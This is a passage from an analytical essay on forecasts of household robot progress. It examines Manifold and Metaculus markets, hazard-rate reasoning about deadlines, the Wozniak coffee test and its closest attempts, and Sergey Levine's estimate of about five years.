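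Ana and Ben could both answer 25% for the fastest scenario and still have very different beliefs about the future. Ana might be certain that a quarter of the panel will pick it and the rest will pick something slower, so she sees no chance that most experts will judge progress to have been that fast. Ben might think there is a 25% chance that events will be so dramatic that everyone picks it, and a 75% chance that nobody does.

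In general, write $S$ for the share of the panel that picks the scenario. A member who reports an average expectation for $S$ of 25% could believe that the chance of a majority picking it,

$$P(S > 0.5),$$

is anything from zero to just under 50%. The upper end would describe somebody who expects either a bare majority or no votes at all, with roughly even odds. Without a further question, nobody can work backwards from the reported share to the probability. Even a correct probability of a majority vote would only predict the panel's opinion, which might be wrong.

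Each scenario also combines household robots with other kinds of AI progress, so panellists have to choose between whole packages. If AI proves famous theorems while robots still can't handle dishes reliably, some panellists will pick the fast scenario because of the theorems and others a slower one because of the robots. A higher predicted share for the fast scenario could then come entirely from progress in software. We would learn far more about robotics forecasts by asking the same people every year when a robot will be able to do the laundry in an unfamiliar home.

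## Household robot questions on Manifold and Metaculus

On Manifold, people have been betting play money since about the end of 2022 on whether anyone will develop a dependable household robot before 2030. The price of the market, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, fell from 67% in January 2025 to 49% by mid-December. During that year, robots running VLAs tidied unfamiliar kitchens and improved through practice.

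Part of that fall comes from the deadline getting closer. To estimate how much, we need to know what the traders were betting on.

### What the robot has to do

By 1 January 2030, a robot somewhere in the world must meet four sets of conditions:

1. It finds its own way around a variety of homes, including doorways, stairs, different floor surfaces, furniture and pets, and it handles fragile objects safely.
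2. It does at least five complete chores from a list of six: cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, plant care and pet care.
3. It adapts to the household's routines and follows specific instructions.
4. It works at least as well as most people would, takes no more than five times as long, and fails at no more than 5% of chores on average. A failure is any error that a person would have to fix for the chore to reach even a minimum standard.

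Independent reviews, testimonials or case studies from real homes must document the performance, and users must be highly satisfied. The market's creator makes the final decision.

This is a hard test. The laundry item alone includes sorting, washing, drying, folding, ironing and putting away. Errors compound over such a long job, so a robot would have to be far more than 95% reliable at each step to finish it 95% of the time. Speed could also be a problem, since Epoch AI found in early 2026 that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people.

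The question is easier to satisfy if vacuuming, sweeping, mopping, dusting and tidying, which are all listed in the cleaning item, each count as a "complete chore". A good cleaning robot would then reach the required five from that item alone. The traders seem to have taken the stricter view. When the company Figure released a video of its Figure 03 humanoid in October 2025, they argued about how much of the laundry item it covered, and one thought only ironing was missing.

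They also disagreed about whether the robot has to be on sale. One pointed out that the criteria don't limit the price or require that the public can buy it. Another replied that a robot can't have satisfied users unless somebody has at least leased it. A third expected one working laboratory machine that would cost a million dollars to run. The market therefore requires something close to reliable unsupervised use, but possibly not a commercial product.

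### The price from 2024 to 2025

No price from before RT-2 survives, so the market can't show whether that release changed anyone's mind. Even an early price might not have helped much. In the oldest comments on Manifold, written just over seven years before the deadline, a trader said that most people were betting NO and that a single enthusiast seemed to be holding the price up.

For much of 2024, the price was between 40% and 55%. The first row of the table comes from a trader's recollection, and the other rows come from archived copies of the market's page. The last column converts each price into a chance per year, as explained below.

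| Date | Price | Traders | Nearest VLA release | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | about 40% | not known | two months before π0 | 9% |
| January 2025 | 67% | 560 | three months after π0 | 20% |
| July 2025 | 52% | 599 | three months after π0.5 | 15% |
| November 2025 | 53% | 636 | same month as π\*0.6 | 17% |
| Mid-December 2025 | 49% | 640 | one month after π\*0.6 | 15% |

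The rise to 67% fits the timing of π0's release in October 2024, but in their comments the traders mentioned Figure's humanoids, the company 1X and OpenAI's language model o1-preview, not π0. One trader asked what had changed since August to take the price from 40% to 60%, and no one cited a robot in reply.

The drop to 52% is harder to explain. Between January and July 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence released π0.5, which met more of this market's conditions than any earlier VLA because it worked in homes that were not in its training data. Even traders who had fully expected such a robot had no reason to lower the price. The only explanation on the December copy of Manifold's page is a reply to a trader who asked why the price hadn't gone up over the past year. Another trader answered "because timelines have extended in general", which seems to refer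 to AI as a whole.

The traders disagreed mainly about whether hardware or software holds robots back, which affects how much weight a VLA should get. One held that software was almost irrelevant, because nobody had built a home device with even two or three motorised joints in a row that was as dependable as an ordinary appliance. He said robots break down because of dirty sensors, worn gripping surfaces and fatigued cables. Another answered that a person controlling a robot remotely can already do nearly all of the listed chores, so software must be the only bottleneck.

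Every better VLA should raise the price if the second trader is right, but hardly any should if the first is. Teleoperation shows that the robot's body can make the movements, but it is little evidence of how long the cables last. However, this market depends on errors during chores and doesn't require years of service, so the second trader's software view fits it better than it would fit a question about robots that people buy and keep.

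By November 2025, the debate on Manifold had shifted to how far to trust the evidence. One trader thought the Figure 03 video showed almost all the necessary skills, but another user objected that the company could have arranged the scene, trained for it and filmed many takes. The market price barely moved, which seems a reasonable response to an edited promotional video.

### How much of the fall comes from the calendar

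The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If it stays constant at $h$ per year, the chance that the event happens within the remaining $T$ years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-hT}.$$

In mid-January 2025 just under five years remained, so a price of 67% implies a hazard rate of about 0.224, or a 20% chance in each year. By mid-December only 4.04 years remained. If the traders had learned nothing in between, the price should have been

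$$1 - e^{-0.224 \times 4.04} \approx 0.60.$$

The price fell 18 points over the year, to 49%. About 7 of those points are explained by the shorter time left before the deadline, and the other 11 reflect a loss of confidence. All of that loss came in the first half of the year. The shorter time alone would have brought the price down to 63% by July, but it was already 52%. From July to December it fell about as far as the passing time would predict, even though Gemini Robotics 1.5, Figure 03 and π\*0.6 all came out in those months.

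A constant hazard rate describes technology poorly, though, because it implies that somebody was as likely to finish this robot in 2025 as in 2029. In January 2025 no robot could do even one of the six chores to the required standard, so a trader who believed the 67% figure must have placed most of that probability in the final two or three years.

Suppose instead that the hazard rate was zero in January 2025 and rises steadily from there. The chance that the robot exists after $t$ years is then

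$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-ct^2},$$

and $c$ has to be about 0.044 to give 67% after five years. Under this assumption nobody expected the robot in 2025, so its absence is hardly news, and the price should still have been about 66% in December. Nearly the whole 18-point fall then needs another explanation.

But the change of mind behind it could be quite small. If traders decided that everything would take one year longer than they'd thought, the chance of making the deadline would fall to

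$$1 - e^{-0.044 \times 4^2} \approx 0.51.$$

A delay of about 13 months gives the observed 49%. The median date would move from the end of 2028 to the beginning of 2030. This modest revision would lower the market price by more than a quarter only because most of the probability was concentrated around the deadline. Calculating the delay implied by such a fall helps distinguish a modest revision from traders giving up on household robots.

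The starting date matters as well. From August 2024, the market rose nine points even as the remaining time shrank by sixteen months. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the implied chance per year rose from 9% to 15%. That period includes every release from π0 to π\*0.6. The August figure comes from one trader's memory, but large buy orders in the 40s from about the same time support it. So traders were more optimistic about household robots at the end of 2025 than before π0, but less optimistic than in the months just after it.

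### What limits the price

A market price can also differ from what its traders believe. When there are only a few large traders, the price partly reflects who has run out of mana, Manifold's play money. In December 2025, one trader offered to buy up to 10,000 mana worth of YES shares at 46%, and wrote that he would buy up to 70% if he had unlimited mana. Another complained of having little mana left to bet.

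Long deadlines make this worse. A trader who is sure the true chance is 70% and buys at 46% expects to gain about 52%, but over four years that is about 11% a year. A market that settles next week may be a better use of the same mana, so a mistaken price can last a long time.

Manifold does report a good overall record, stating on the page for *Will the least expensive home humanoid robot cost less than $5,000* that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That record can only come from markets that have already settled, so markets with a 2030 deadline could not have contributed much to it. A change of two or three points in the household robot market is best ignored. The fall from 67% to 52% is too large to ignore, although one or two big traders could have caused much of it.

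### Cooks, LEGO and diapers on Metaculus

Metaculus participants enter forecasts without betting, so they cannot run out of money. Three of its questions about skilled household work have figures from both before and after the main releases of 2025.

The strictest question is Barnett's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, which has a deadline of 2030. The robot must work in at least three kitchens that were not in its training data and prepare at least twenty dishes from an ordinary cookbook, each with three or more ingredients and some real preparation. It may take up to a week to learn where things are. After that, it must take no more than 130% of a professional cook's time and fail on no more than 1% of its dishes. Cooking all twenty dishes in all three kitchens without a mistake would give only 60 successes, enough to show a failure rate below about 5%, but not below 1%.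 The Metaculus staff would have to decide whether that met the requirement.

The community prediction for Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* was 27% in October 2024 and 26% that December. A later copy on Metaculus still showed 26% in the summer of 2025. About 300 people had forecast each time. Manifold's version of the question stood at 28% in May 2025, with 11 traders, and at 24% in September, the next dated price, with 12.

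With a constant hazard rate, the 27% forecast for cooking robots would have fallen to 23% by August 2025 as the deadline approached. Forecasters who stayed at 26% may have become slightly more hopeful, or they may have entered a forecast in 2023 and never updated it.

Forecasts varied widely around the 26%. In December 2024, a quarter were below 12% and another quarter were above 54%. Still, the community thought AI was less likely to succeed at cooking than at software tasks. Barnett's question belongs to a group about challenges that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed for AI, all with the same deadline. When the cooking question stood at 27%, the community gave 83% to AI translating mathematical proofs into a form that software can check, and 88% to AI writing long programs without bugs.

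The LEGO question shows clearer signs of neglect. The median for Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* was September 2026 in a copy saved in December 2024 and March 2027 in one from October or November 2025. In both copies, a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed without the question resolving, with lower quartiles of June 2024 and April 2025.

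Many forecasters had probably not updated their predictions, though a few may have thought that some robot had already met the standard unnoticed. The number of participants rose only from 214 to 219 between the copies, so few new people joined to correct the old forecasts. If we discard the probability on past dates and spread the rest evenly between the published quartiles, the medians for both copies fall in late 2028, about two months apart. This removes most of the apparent six-month slip, along with the impression that forecasters expected a LEGO-building robot within two years.

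The question furthest from being settled concerns a robot that the public can buy and that changes a baby's diaper reliably, safely and without help. On Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale*, the median forecast was June 2040 in December 2024, with 17 forecasters, and July 2041 in late 2025, with 18. The date moved 13 months later in about 11 months, so the expected wait stayed at roughly fifteen and a half years. With so few forecasters, though, one newcomer could have moved the median by a year. The expected wait for a robot that does laundry also stayed about the same in the surveys of AI researchers.

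That late 2025 copy also includes a forecast date for a "reliable and general household robot", almost the same title as Manifold's market. The median of 53 people's forecasts was August 2032, with the middle half of the probability between April 2029 and June 2038. No earlier figure survives. Those quartiles imply about a 30% chance before 2030, while Manifold's traders were at 53% in November. The two questions may have different criteria despite their similar titles. If they don't, the two groups disagreed by more than 20 points at about the same time, which is more than the Manifold price moved in all of 2025.

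### Robots for under $20,000

The community prediction on one Metaculus question rose from 41.9% in October 2025 to 45% within a few weeks, and to 74% by July 2026. The question, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, covers a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. With less time left before 2030, the prediction would have fallen from 45% to about 39% if nothing else had changed, so the rise to 74% understates how much forecasters' views shifted.

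The reasons forecasters give on the page for a higher probability include Physical Intelligence's announcement of π0.7, falling prices from Chinese mass production and the many robots that already cost less than $20,000. They also count uncertainty about the resolution criteria as a reason for a higher forecast, presumably because a loose standard is easier to meet. For example, a robot that learned from video to load a dishwasher might well qualify even if it broke a plate in every load. They cite the need for teleoperation to teach complex tasks as a reason for a lower forecast.

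The price condition is much less vague, and one of the best-known household robots is priced right at the limit. 1X plans to deliver its NEO humanoid to its first private customers in the United States by the end of 2026, for at least $20,000 or about $500 a month to rent, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*. A small discount would meet the condition without making the robot any better at housework.

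New participants may also have caused much of the rise. The number of forecasters grew from about 72 to 112 while the prediction went from 45% to 74%. If all 40 newcomers put the chance above 74%, and 16 of the original 72 already did, a simple median could have reached 74% without anyone in the first group changing their mind.

### Did price and performance move apart?

These figures suggest that forecasters became more confident that robots would be cheap and available, but not that they would be dependable. That would be a sensible reaction to the evidence, since π0.7 widened the range of tasks a robot could attempt and manufacturers cut their prices, while hardly anyone published failure rates from ordinary homes.

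The table shows the Metaculus questions that bear on the pattern.

| Question | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Competent cook in any kitchen before 2030 | 27% (October 2024) | 26% (summer 2025) |
| LEGO building as good as a kindergartner's | September 2026 (December 2024) | March 2027 (late 2025) |
| Diaper-changing robot on sale | June 2040 (December 2024) | July 2041 (late 2025) |
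| Reliable and general household robot | none survives | August 2032 (late 2025) |
| Humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031 | 4.7 million (November 2024) | 3.47 million (October 2025) |
| Video-taught robot under $20,000 before 2030 | about 45% (late 2025) | 74% (July 2026) |

The latest figures for the performance questions come from summer or late 2025, before most of the rise in the $20,000 question. The chance of a competent cook may also have jumped after π0.7, or it may have stayed at 26%. Without a figure from 2026, the pattern may reflect a difference between two years rather than between two kinds of question.

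In the one period that covers both kinds of question, the availability forecast fell. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) had a median of 4.7 million humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031. By October 2025, the forecast on a second version of the question was 3.47 million. The drop may be noise, since the two versions had only 17 and 23 forecasters and the quartiles of the first were 1.6 and 11.3 million.

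Even the lower figure looks high. Fortune (2026) reported a Bank of America projection that total yearly humanoid shipments would grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. Growth at a constant percentage rate would add up to about 2.4 million robots over the five years. The Metaculus forecasters therefore expected more humanoids in domestic work alone than Bank of America, which was very optimistic about the industry, expected for all uses.

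Wider optimism about AI is another possible cause of the rise in 2026. In late February, the Metaculus community expected the first general AI system in April 2033, according to a copy stored by Longterm Wiki. By July, the expected date was November 2030. Forecasters who had revised their view of AI that much would probably have raised their forecasts on the $20,000 question too, even without π0.7. However, the criteria for general AI include assembling a complicated model car, so better robots could have moved both forecasts.

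Some forecasters did react to the robots themselves on one dexterity question. In June 2026, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030. Its 19 forecasters had listed π0.7 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 as reasons for an earlier date, and the need for millimetre precision as a reason for a later one. No earlier median survives, so the size of the reaction is unknown.

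The pattern is thus a reasonable guess, supported by one good example. There is stronger evidence that forecasters gave lower odds to robots that had to be more dependable. In late 2025, they put the chance before 2030 at about 45% for a cheap robot that learns from video, about 30% for a general household robot and 26% for a competent robot cook, though the latest figure for the cook was from that summer.

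### Small print

In some other markets, the forecast can depend heavily on wording that few readers check. Manifold's *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?* stood at 40% in November 2025, with 55 traders and no surviving record of earlier prices. Its title sets a deadline at the end of 2029, but its description refers to what robots can do in December 2030. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the extra year changes the probability by about seven percentage points. After a trader asked what "commercially available" meant, the creator ruled out waitlists and sales to a few selected celebrities.

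Teleoperation can also decide how a question resolves. The creator of Manifold's *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots* ruled in October 2025 that 1X's NEO did not count, because a person controls it remotely most of the time. The same robots would qualify on a question that counted all sales. Manifold's *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?*, which stood at 79% in April 2025 with 17 traders, could resolve yes even if none of the robots could wash dishes.

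In March 2026, Manifold's *When will a humanoid robot be able to unbox* displayed a date of June 2034 for a humanoid that can assemble a new LEGO set of more than 5,000 pieces. That date is a mean, but the traders' median was in 2029. The mean is later because they gave a 6% chance that the task would take until the second half of the century. With only four traders, neither date deserves much attention, but a reader who compared the 2034 mean with a Metaculus median would see a five-year disagreement that doesn't exist.

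Several other questions have only one dated forecast, which is not enough to show movement. As of October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected Tesla's humanoid to be available to American consumers in May 2029. As of December 2024, forecasters on the Metaculus question *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available* expected one for under $1,000 in December 2031.

A newer group of questions, the Epoch AI Robotics Series, may give better evidence if people keep forecasting on it. In December 2026, *Questions by exmateriae* showed 18 people forecasting how far robots will spread through American homes before 2033. They estimated that 3.77 of the question's criteria would be met. Another 16 people expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032.

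The forecast for a house-building robot is surprisingly early. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 did not expect a machine to be able to wire a new home until 2040, and in late 2025 forecasters still expected a diaper-changing robot in 2041. Different people answered at different times, and three years of progress may explain much of the gap with the researchers. The gap between the house and diaper forecasts is easier to justify. A robot that hangs a door badly can take it down and try again, and an inspector can check the house before anyone lives in it. Parents would want to know how often a diaper-changing robot makes mistakes before they let it near their baby, and forecasters still had almost no data on that.

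## The coffee test

To pass the coffee test, a robot has to go into a house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. By early December 2026 several robots had done parts of this, but nobody had publicly documented one doing all of it.

### From a remark to a test

The idea comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (July 2007) quoted his interview with the Brazilian magazine IDG Now, in which he predicted that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". The robot would have to open the door, take a wrong turn, come back, find the kitchen and work out which object might be a coffee machine. Wozniak thought nobody could program all this, so the robot would have to learn it by watching people.

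The blogger replied that engineers can program any task they fully understand. The blogger was probably right to reject "never", but Wozniak was closer to right about the method, because VLAs learn household jobs from recordings of people doing them.

In October 2009, researchers met at the University of Tennessee to plan a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. They wanted tasks that a program written for one purpose could not do. One participant turned Wozniak's remark into the "Wozniak Test" and, in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, called it a "pons asinorum", or first serious hurdle, for AGI with a body. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, promoted it to an equivalent of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.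 Their version has five steps:

1. The robot knocks or rings, explains itself to the householder and goes in when invited.
2. It finds the kitchen.
3. It finds the equipment and supplies.
4. It makes coffee to the householder's taste.
5. It serves the coffee in another room.

The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection to the developers and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. It must also avoid the pets, follow a pointing finger and respond sensibly if it has knocked on the wrong door. Adams and colleagues thought a ten-year-old could manage this in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice.

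The test only works if the house is unfamiliar to the robot. Fortune (2023) described a Brooklyn coffee shop where customers order on a touchscreen and a robot makes the drinks, but a shop can arrange everything around its robot. As the Foresight post pointed out, a developer who only wanted coffee would save money by building a coffee maker into the robot.

Most people know a shorter version of the test, which *Possible explanations for the slow progress of AI research* (2019) repeats in a list of AGI tests. A machine must enter an average American home, find the coffee machine, coffee and a mug, add water and push the right buttons. It doesn't have to talk to the householder or carry the coffee to the other room. Talking has become the easier of those two tasks for AI, but carrying a full, hot cup past a dog is still hard, so the shorter version is probably a good deal easier than the full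 one.

Wozniak later took a more hopeful view. He told Computerworld that if he were young, he would go into robotics and design such a machine. Assembly Magazine reported that he challenged inventors to build one that could brew coffee in his house.

### Which steps robots have shown

| Step | Shown separately | Shown together with other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Enter an unfamiliar house | Partly: robots have worked in new homes, but none has reportedly talked its way in at the door | With some chores, but not with making coffee |
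| Find the kitchen | Largely: robots already find their way around large buildings | Not with making coffee |
| Find machine, coffee, water and cup | Mostly: robots have found mugs and coffee in unfamiliar places | With mixing instant coffee |
| Operate an unknown machine | Barely: π0.7 used an air fryer, with coaching | With placing and collecting the cup, on known machines only |
| Serve in another room | Partly: robots have fetched and carried other items | Not after making coffee in a new home |

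Finding the kitchen is among the easier steps because small errors matter less in navigation. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be 10 cm off when crossing a room, but not when grasping a glass. They found few demonstrations of robots using kitchen appliances other than dishwashers, and listed unfamiliar appliance controls as an open problem even for robots that could work in new homes. The espresso robot that ran for 13 hours had already practised on the machine it used.

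The thinking can also go wrong when the hands are perfect. In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a person acted as the robot and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the directions. The model made three mistakes that it could not recover from without human help. The writer estimated that an experienced person would need about seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, which works out at one such mistake every 2.3 minutes of human work. If mistakes came at random at that rate, the chance of finishing without one would be

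$$e^{-7/2.33} \approx 0.05.$$

This was a single attempt, and Sonnet 4.5 is now an old model. In the HomeBody trials, GPT-6 Astra directed a robot that collected coffee bags in an unfamiliar kitchen. But the Sonnet 4.5 experiment is still evidence that clumsy hands are not the only thing keeping robots from passing the test.

### The closest attempts

The best-documented attempt came from the University of Edinburgh in March 2025. Ruaridh Mon-Williams, a PhD student at Edinburgh, MIT and Princeton, led the study, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025), an arm with seven movable joints interpreted a spoken request, searched a kitchen for a mug and worked out how to open drawers with mechanisms it had never encountered. It then mixed coffee from a jar with water from a kettle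 in a set ratio, and it could adapt if somebody moved the mug.

That covers the third step and a simple form of the fourth. But the arm did not enter a house or look for the kitchen. The coffee was instant, according to a second announcement (University of Edinburgh, 2025), so the robot did not have to figure out a coffee machine, which is probably the hardest part of the test. It did have to find the mug, which other attempts have often skipped.

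In *Being-0* (2025), from the same month, a humanoid carried a cup to a coffee machine, placed it and moved on to choosing a drink on the display. The robot worked in a laboratory room and had a map that included the machine. One task in *RobotAgentBench*, published in October 2026, starts with the cup and beans already at the machine. The robot positions the cup, pours in the beans, runs the machine and takes the cup away. Researchers who still considered this a challenge presumably did not think robots could easily pass the whole coffee test.

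Robot companies have made more progress on working in unfamiliar houses. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its humanoid to work in them without new training. He posted four hours of video, but his posts do not mention coffee or give a success rate. Still, this is the nearest any company has come to the test's setting. Apple trained its HALO system in 1,000 virtual homes, and it then succeeded 91% of the time in real interiors it had not seen, according to Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026). These results suggest that the unfamiliar house is no longer the main obstacle.

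The most impressive recent cooking video shows a humanoid from the start-up Tau Robotics making its founder a burger in one continuous take and then cleaning up. Edwards (2026), in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger*, reported on 5 December that the footage ran at up to four times normal speed. A burger is arguably harder to make than coffee, and the continuous take rules out hidden cuts, but a person could still have been operating the robot. De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, reported that a person was remotely controlling Tau's $30-an-hour housekeeping robot when a San Francisco customer tried it in August. Unless Tau documents that the burger robot worked autonomously in a kitchen it hadn't practised in, the video should count as only weak evidence about the coffee test.

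The same caution applies to claims by the Chinese companies AgiBot and Matrix Robotics that their humanoids can serve coffee to visitors. In *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense said most humanoids people see are teleoperated or limited to very specific paths and chores.

None of these attempts met the test, in either the long or the short version.

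### What Manifold's traders expect

Manifold has several markets on whether a robot will be created that can pass Steve Wozniak's coffee test, with different deadlines but the same criteria. At least once, the robot must enter an unfamiliar home, find the kitchen, identify what it needs, adjust to the equipment there and make a proper cup of coffee within 20 minutes. Somebody must publish a report on the robot and its performance, and a journal or news outlet must cover it.

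If a person takes seven minutes, the time limit allows a robot at most about three times as long. Many household robots are slower than that even when they make no mistakes.

| Market | Date | Forecast | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot passes before 2035 | January 2025 | 92% | 8 |
| Robot passes before 2030 | April 2025 | 80% | 14 |
| Year in which a robot passes | July 2025 | July 2030 (mean) | 23 |
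| Robot passes before 2029 | November 2025 | 56% | 18 |
| Robot passes before 2029 | May 2026 | 73% | 22 |

The forecasts are inconsistent. In April 2025, Manifold showed an 80% chance of a pass by the end of 2029. In July 2025, Manifold's *In what year will a robot be created* gave a 38% chance by the end of 2027 and another 33% for 2028 to 2030, or 71% by the end of 2030. If we spread the probability evenly within each period, this date market gave only about 60% by the end of 2029. The July 2030 date is a mean, while the median falls in early 2029.

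By November 2025, a trader had asked on Manifold why the 2029 and 2030 markets were so far apart, but nobody gave a reason for the gap. If the 2030 price was still near 80%, the gap implied a 24% chance that a robot would first pass in 2029. If none had passed before 2029, the chance of one passing that year would be 55%, compared with about 23% a year until then.

These inconsistencies last because so few people trade. Trading in the 2030 market totaled only 338 mana by April 2025, so correcting the price would have earned a trader almost nothing. The Manifold price of 92% for a pass before 2035 came from eight people.

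The rise from 56% to 73% is the most interesting movement. If the yearly chance of a pass had stayed constant, the price would have fallen to about 50% by May 2026 as the deadline approached. The new price implies that the yearly chance rose from 23% to 39%. Physical Intelligence released π\*0.6 and π0.7 in those six months, and both were good reasons for more optimism about a first pass. But the traders mention neither in their comments. They point to a video from the Chinese robot company MindOn and to SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind system that acts in virtual worlds. The market gained only four traders and roughly 400 mana of trading over the period, so the rise may reflect no more than the arrival of a few enthusiasts.

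A stricter version of the test, which requires a robot to make coffee without mistakes in three unfamiliar places as complex as an ordinary home, has a later forecast. The median expert expects this in 2034, according to Gunz's *The robot coffee test* (2026). Imnovation Hub's *The Dawn of Intelligent Robotics and the Shift in How We Work* traces the figure to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026), so it isn't a survey of roboticists.

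A robot with an 80% chance of success in any one home has only a 51% chance of succeeding in all three required homes. The panel's experts could therefore agree with Manifold's traders about when a robot will first pass and still give a date several years later.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* criticizes the institute's slowest scenario for AI progress by the end of 2030 for including household robots that make coffee in some modern homes. Those robots need a consistent environment and occasional human guidance, so they would fail both the Manifold test and the stricter one. Even so, the scenario assumes a lot of progress for the slow end of the range.

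### Can a human pass?

Manifold's *Will a human be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's* parodies these markets. Traders bet on whether a human will pass before 2040, under the same rules about reports and press coverage. In July 2025 its 23 traders gave this a 76% chance.

People make coffee in unfamiliar houses every day, so the missing 24 points can't come from doubts about ability. A market resolves YES only if two things happen:

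$$P(\text{YES}) = P(\text{pass}) \times P(\text{accepted proof} \mid \text{pass}).$$

For humans the first factor is almost 1, so the second is about 0.76. Nobody has much reason to publish a report on a human's "design" and performance at making coffee, or to persuade a journalist to cover it. The creator could also use discretion in deciding the result.

The discount for robots must be smaller. If a robot's pass also had only a 76% chance of being proven, a price of 80% would require a 105% chance that a robot passes. A company whose robot passed would want the publicity, so a discount of perhaps 5% seems more reasonable. The May 2026 price of 73% would then imply about a 77% chance that a robot passes.

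Some of the 24 points may also reflect the distant deadline, since even a trader certain to win would earn only about 2% a year by buying at 76%.

### What one pass would show

A pass would show that one robot can do all the steps in a row in an unfamiliar home, which would be an advance on anything demonstrated so far. But a single success could come from a robot that succeeds 10% of the time or one that succeeds 99% of the time. Even if the company announced a single attempt in advance, success would be only about ten times as likely with the better robot. A video picked from many attempts would barely help distinguish the two, as with laundry clips.

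A pass would also be weaker evidence of general ability than Adams and colleagues expected. They thought the test was extremely difficult to cheat, because the only economical way to pass was to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. Since then, companies have started paying people to record the same movements over and over. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoids. A company that wanted to pass the test could collect such recordings in hundreds of kitchens, and its robot might pass without being able to do a similar chore, such as washing the cup. A pass would still be some evidence of general skill, because much of what the robot learned, such as opening cupboards and pouring, would help with other chores.

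### A version with many homes

A better test would use 60 homes that the developers had not seen, chosen at random from volunteers with no connection to the company. The sample would include filter, pod and espresso machines as well as French presses, because a robot that only has to press a button on a pod machine avoids most of the difficulty. One Manifold trader made the same point and hoped for tests in several homes, with the robot asking which method the householder prefers. An independent observer would record the time, any breakage and every intervention, and would publish all attempts, including failures.

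The number of homes matters more than the number of cups, because attempts in the same kitchen tend to succeed or fail together. If a tester makes $n$ attempts, $m$ of them in each home, and the results within a home have a correlation of $\rho$, the attempts are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 300 attempts spread over 30 homes carry about as much information as 55 independent attempts. One attempt in each of 60 homes does slightly better with a fifth of the coffee, and 60 clean runs would be just enough to put the failure rate below 5%.

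A buyer would also want to know whether the robot keeps working after the first cup. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, says reliability in real environments remains very complex and costly to achieve, even for chores robots can already do, according to Qahwa World's *Robots and Coffee*. The testers could therefore leave robots in ten of the homes for a month, have each make a cup every morning, and count how often somebody has to step in. This would measure deployment reliability separately from transfer, since a robot might make coffee in almost any kitchen on the first day and still spill a cup every week.

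## Sergey Levine and the case for household robots by about 2030

Sergey Levine wants a household robot that can work for six months or a year from a single instruction, having dinner ready at six, doing the laundry on Saturdays and asking every Monday what to buy. Levine studies robot learning at Berkeley and co-founded Physical Intelligence, which makes the π models. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he estimated that such a robot was about five years away.

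### What "2030" leaves out

Patel first asked for the years by which this vision had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of being realized. Levine didn't name any years, but said he thinks less about when the technology will be finished than about when robots will be useful enough to be put to work and learn from it, which he hoped was only a year or two away. Patel then asked about a machine that could run his house as well as a human housekeeper. Levine replied that robots would take on more work gradually, perhaps making coffee at first and later running the whole coffee shop.

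When Patel asked again for a median, Levine said it was probably a single-digit number of years. Patel suggested somewhere between five and ten, and Levine answered, "I think five is a good median."

The episode's summary turns this exchange into a median of 2030 for robots that run households entirely autonomously. The arithmetic is right, but the conditions have gone. Just before he gave the number, Levine had said that single digits were reasonable if researchers were a bit lucky and everything went roughly as planned. A date that assumes good luck comes earlier than a true median. Suppose there is a 70% chance that things go to plan, in which case the robot has even odds of existing by 2030, and that otherwise its chance is only 10%. The overall chance is then

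$$0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.38.$$

Levine may already have allowed for bad luck when he said five years, but he didn't say so. He also chose the lowest number in the range Patel offered, and might have answered differently if Patel had offered another range.

Levine's forecast is most safely read as roughly even odds that somebody would have a capable robot housekeeper by autumn 2030, whether or not many people could buy one. The summary could also lead readers to imagine such robots in many homes by then. When Patel inferred that robots would be able to do most blue-collar work in five years, Levine declined to say what share they could do, and he expected robots working alongside people to come first.

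Two months later, Manifold's traders gave a dependable household robot a 53% chance before 2030, and the Metaculus median for a similar robot was August 2032, so Levine's date was not unusually early. His company benefits if investors believe him, so his reasons should count for more than how confident he sounds.

### What changed after 2020

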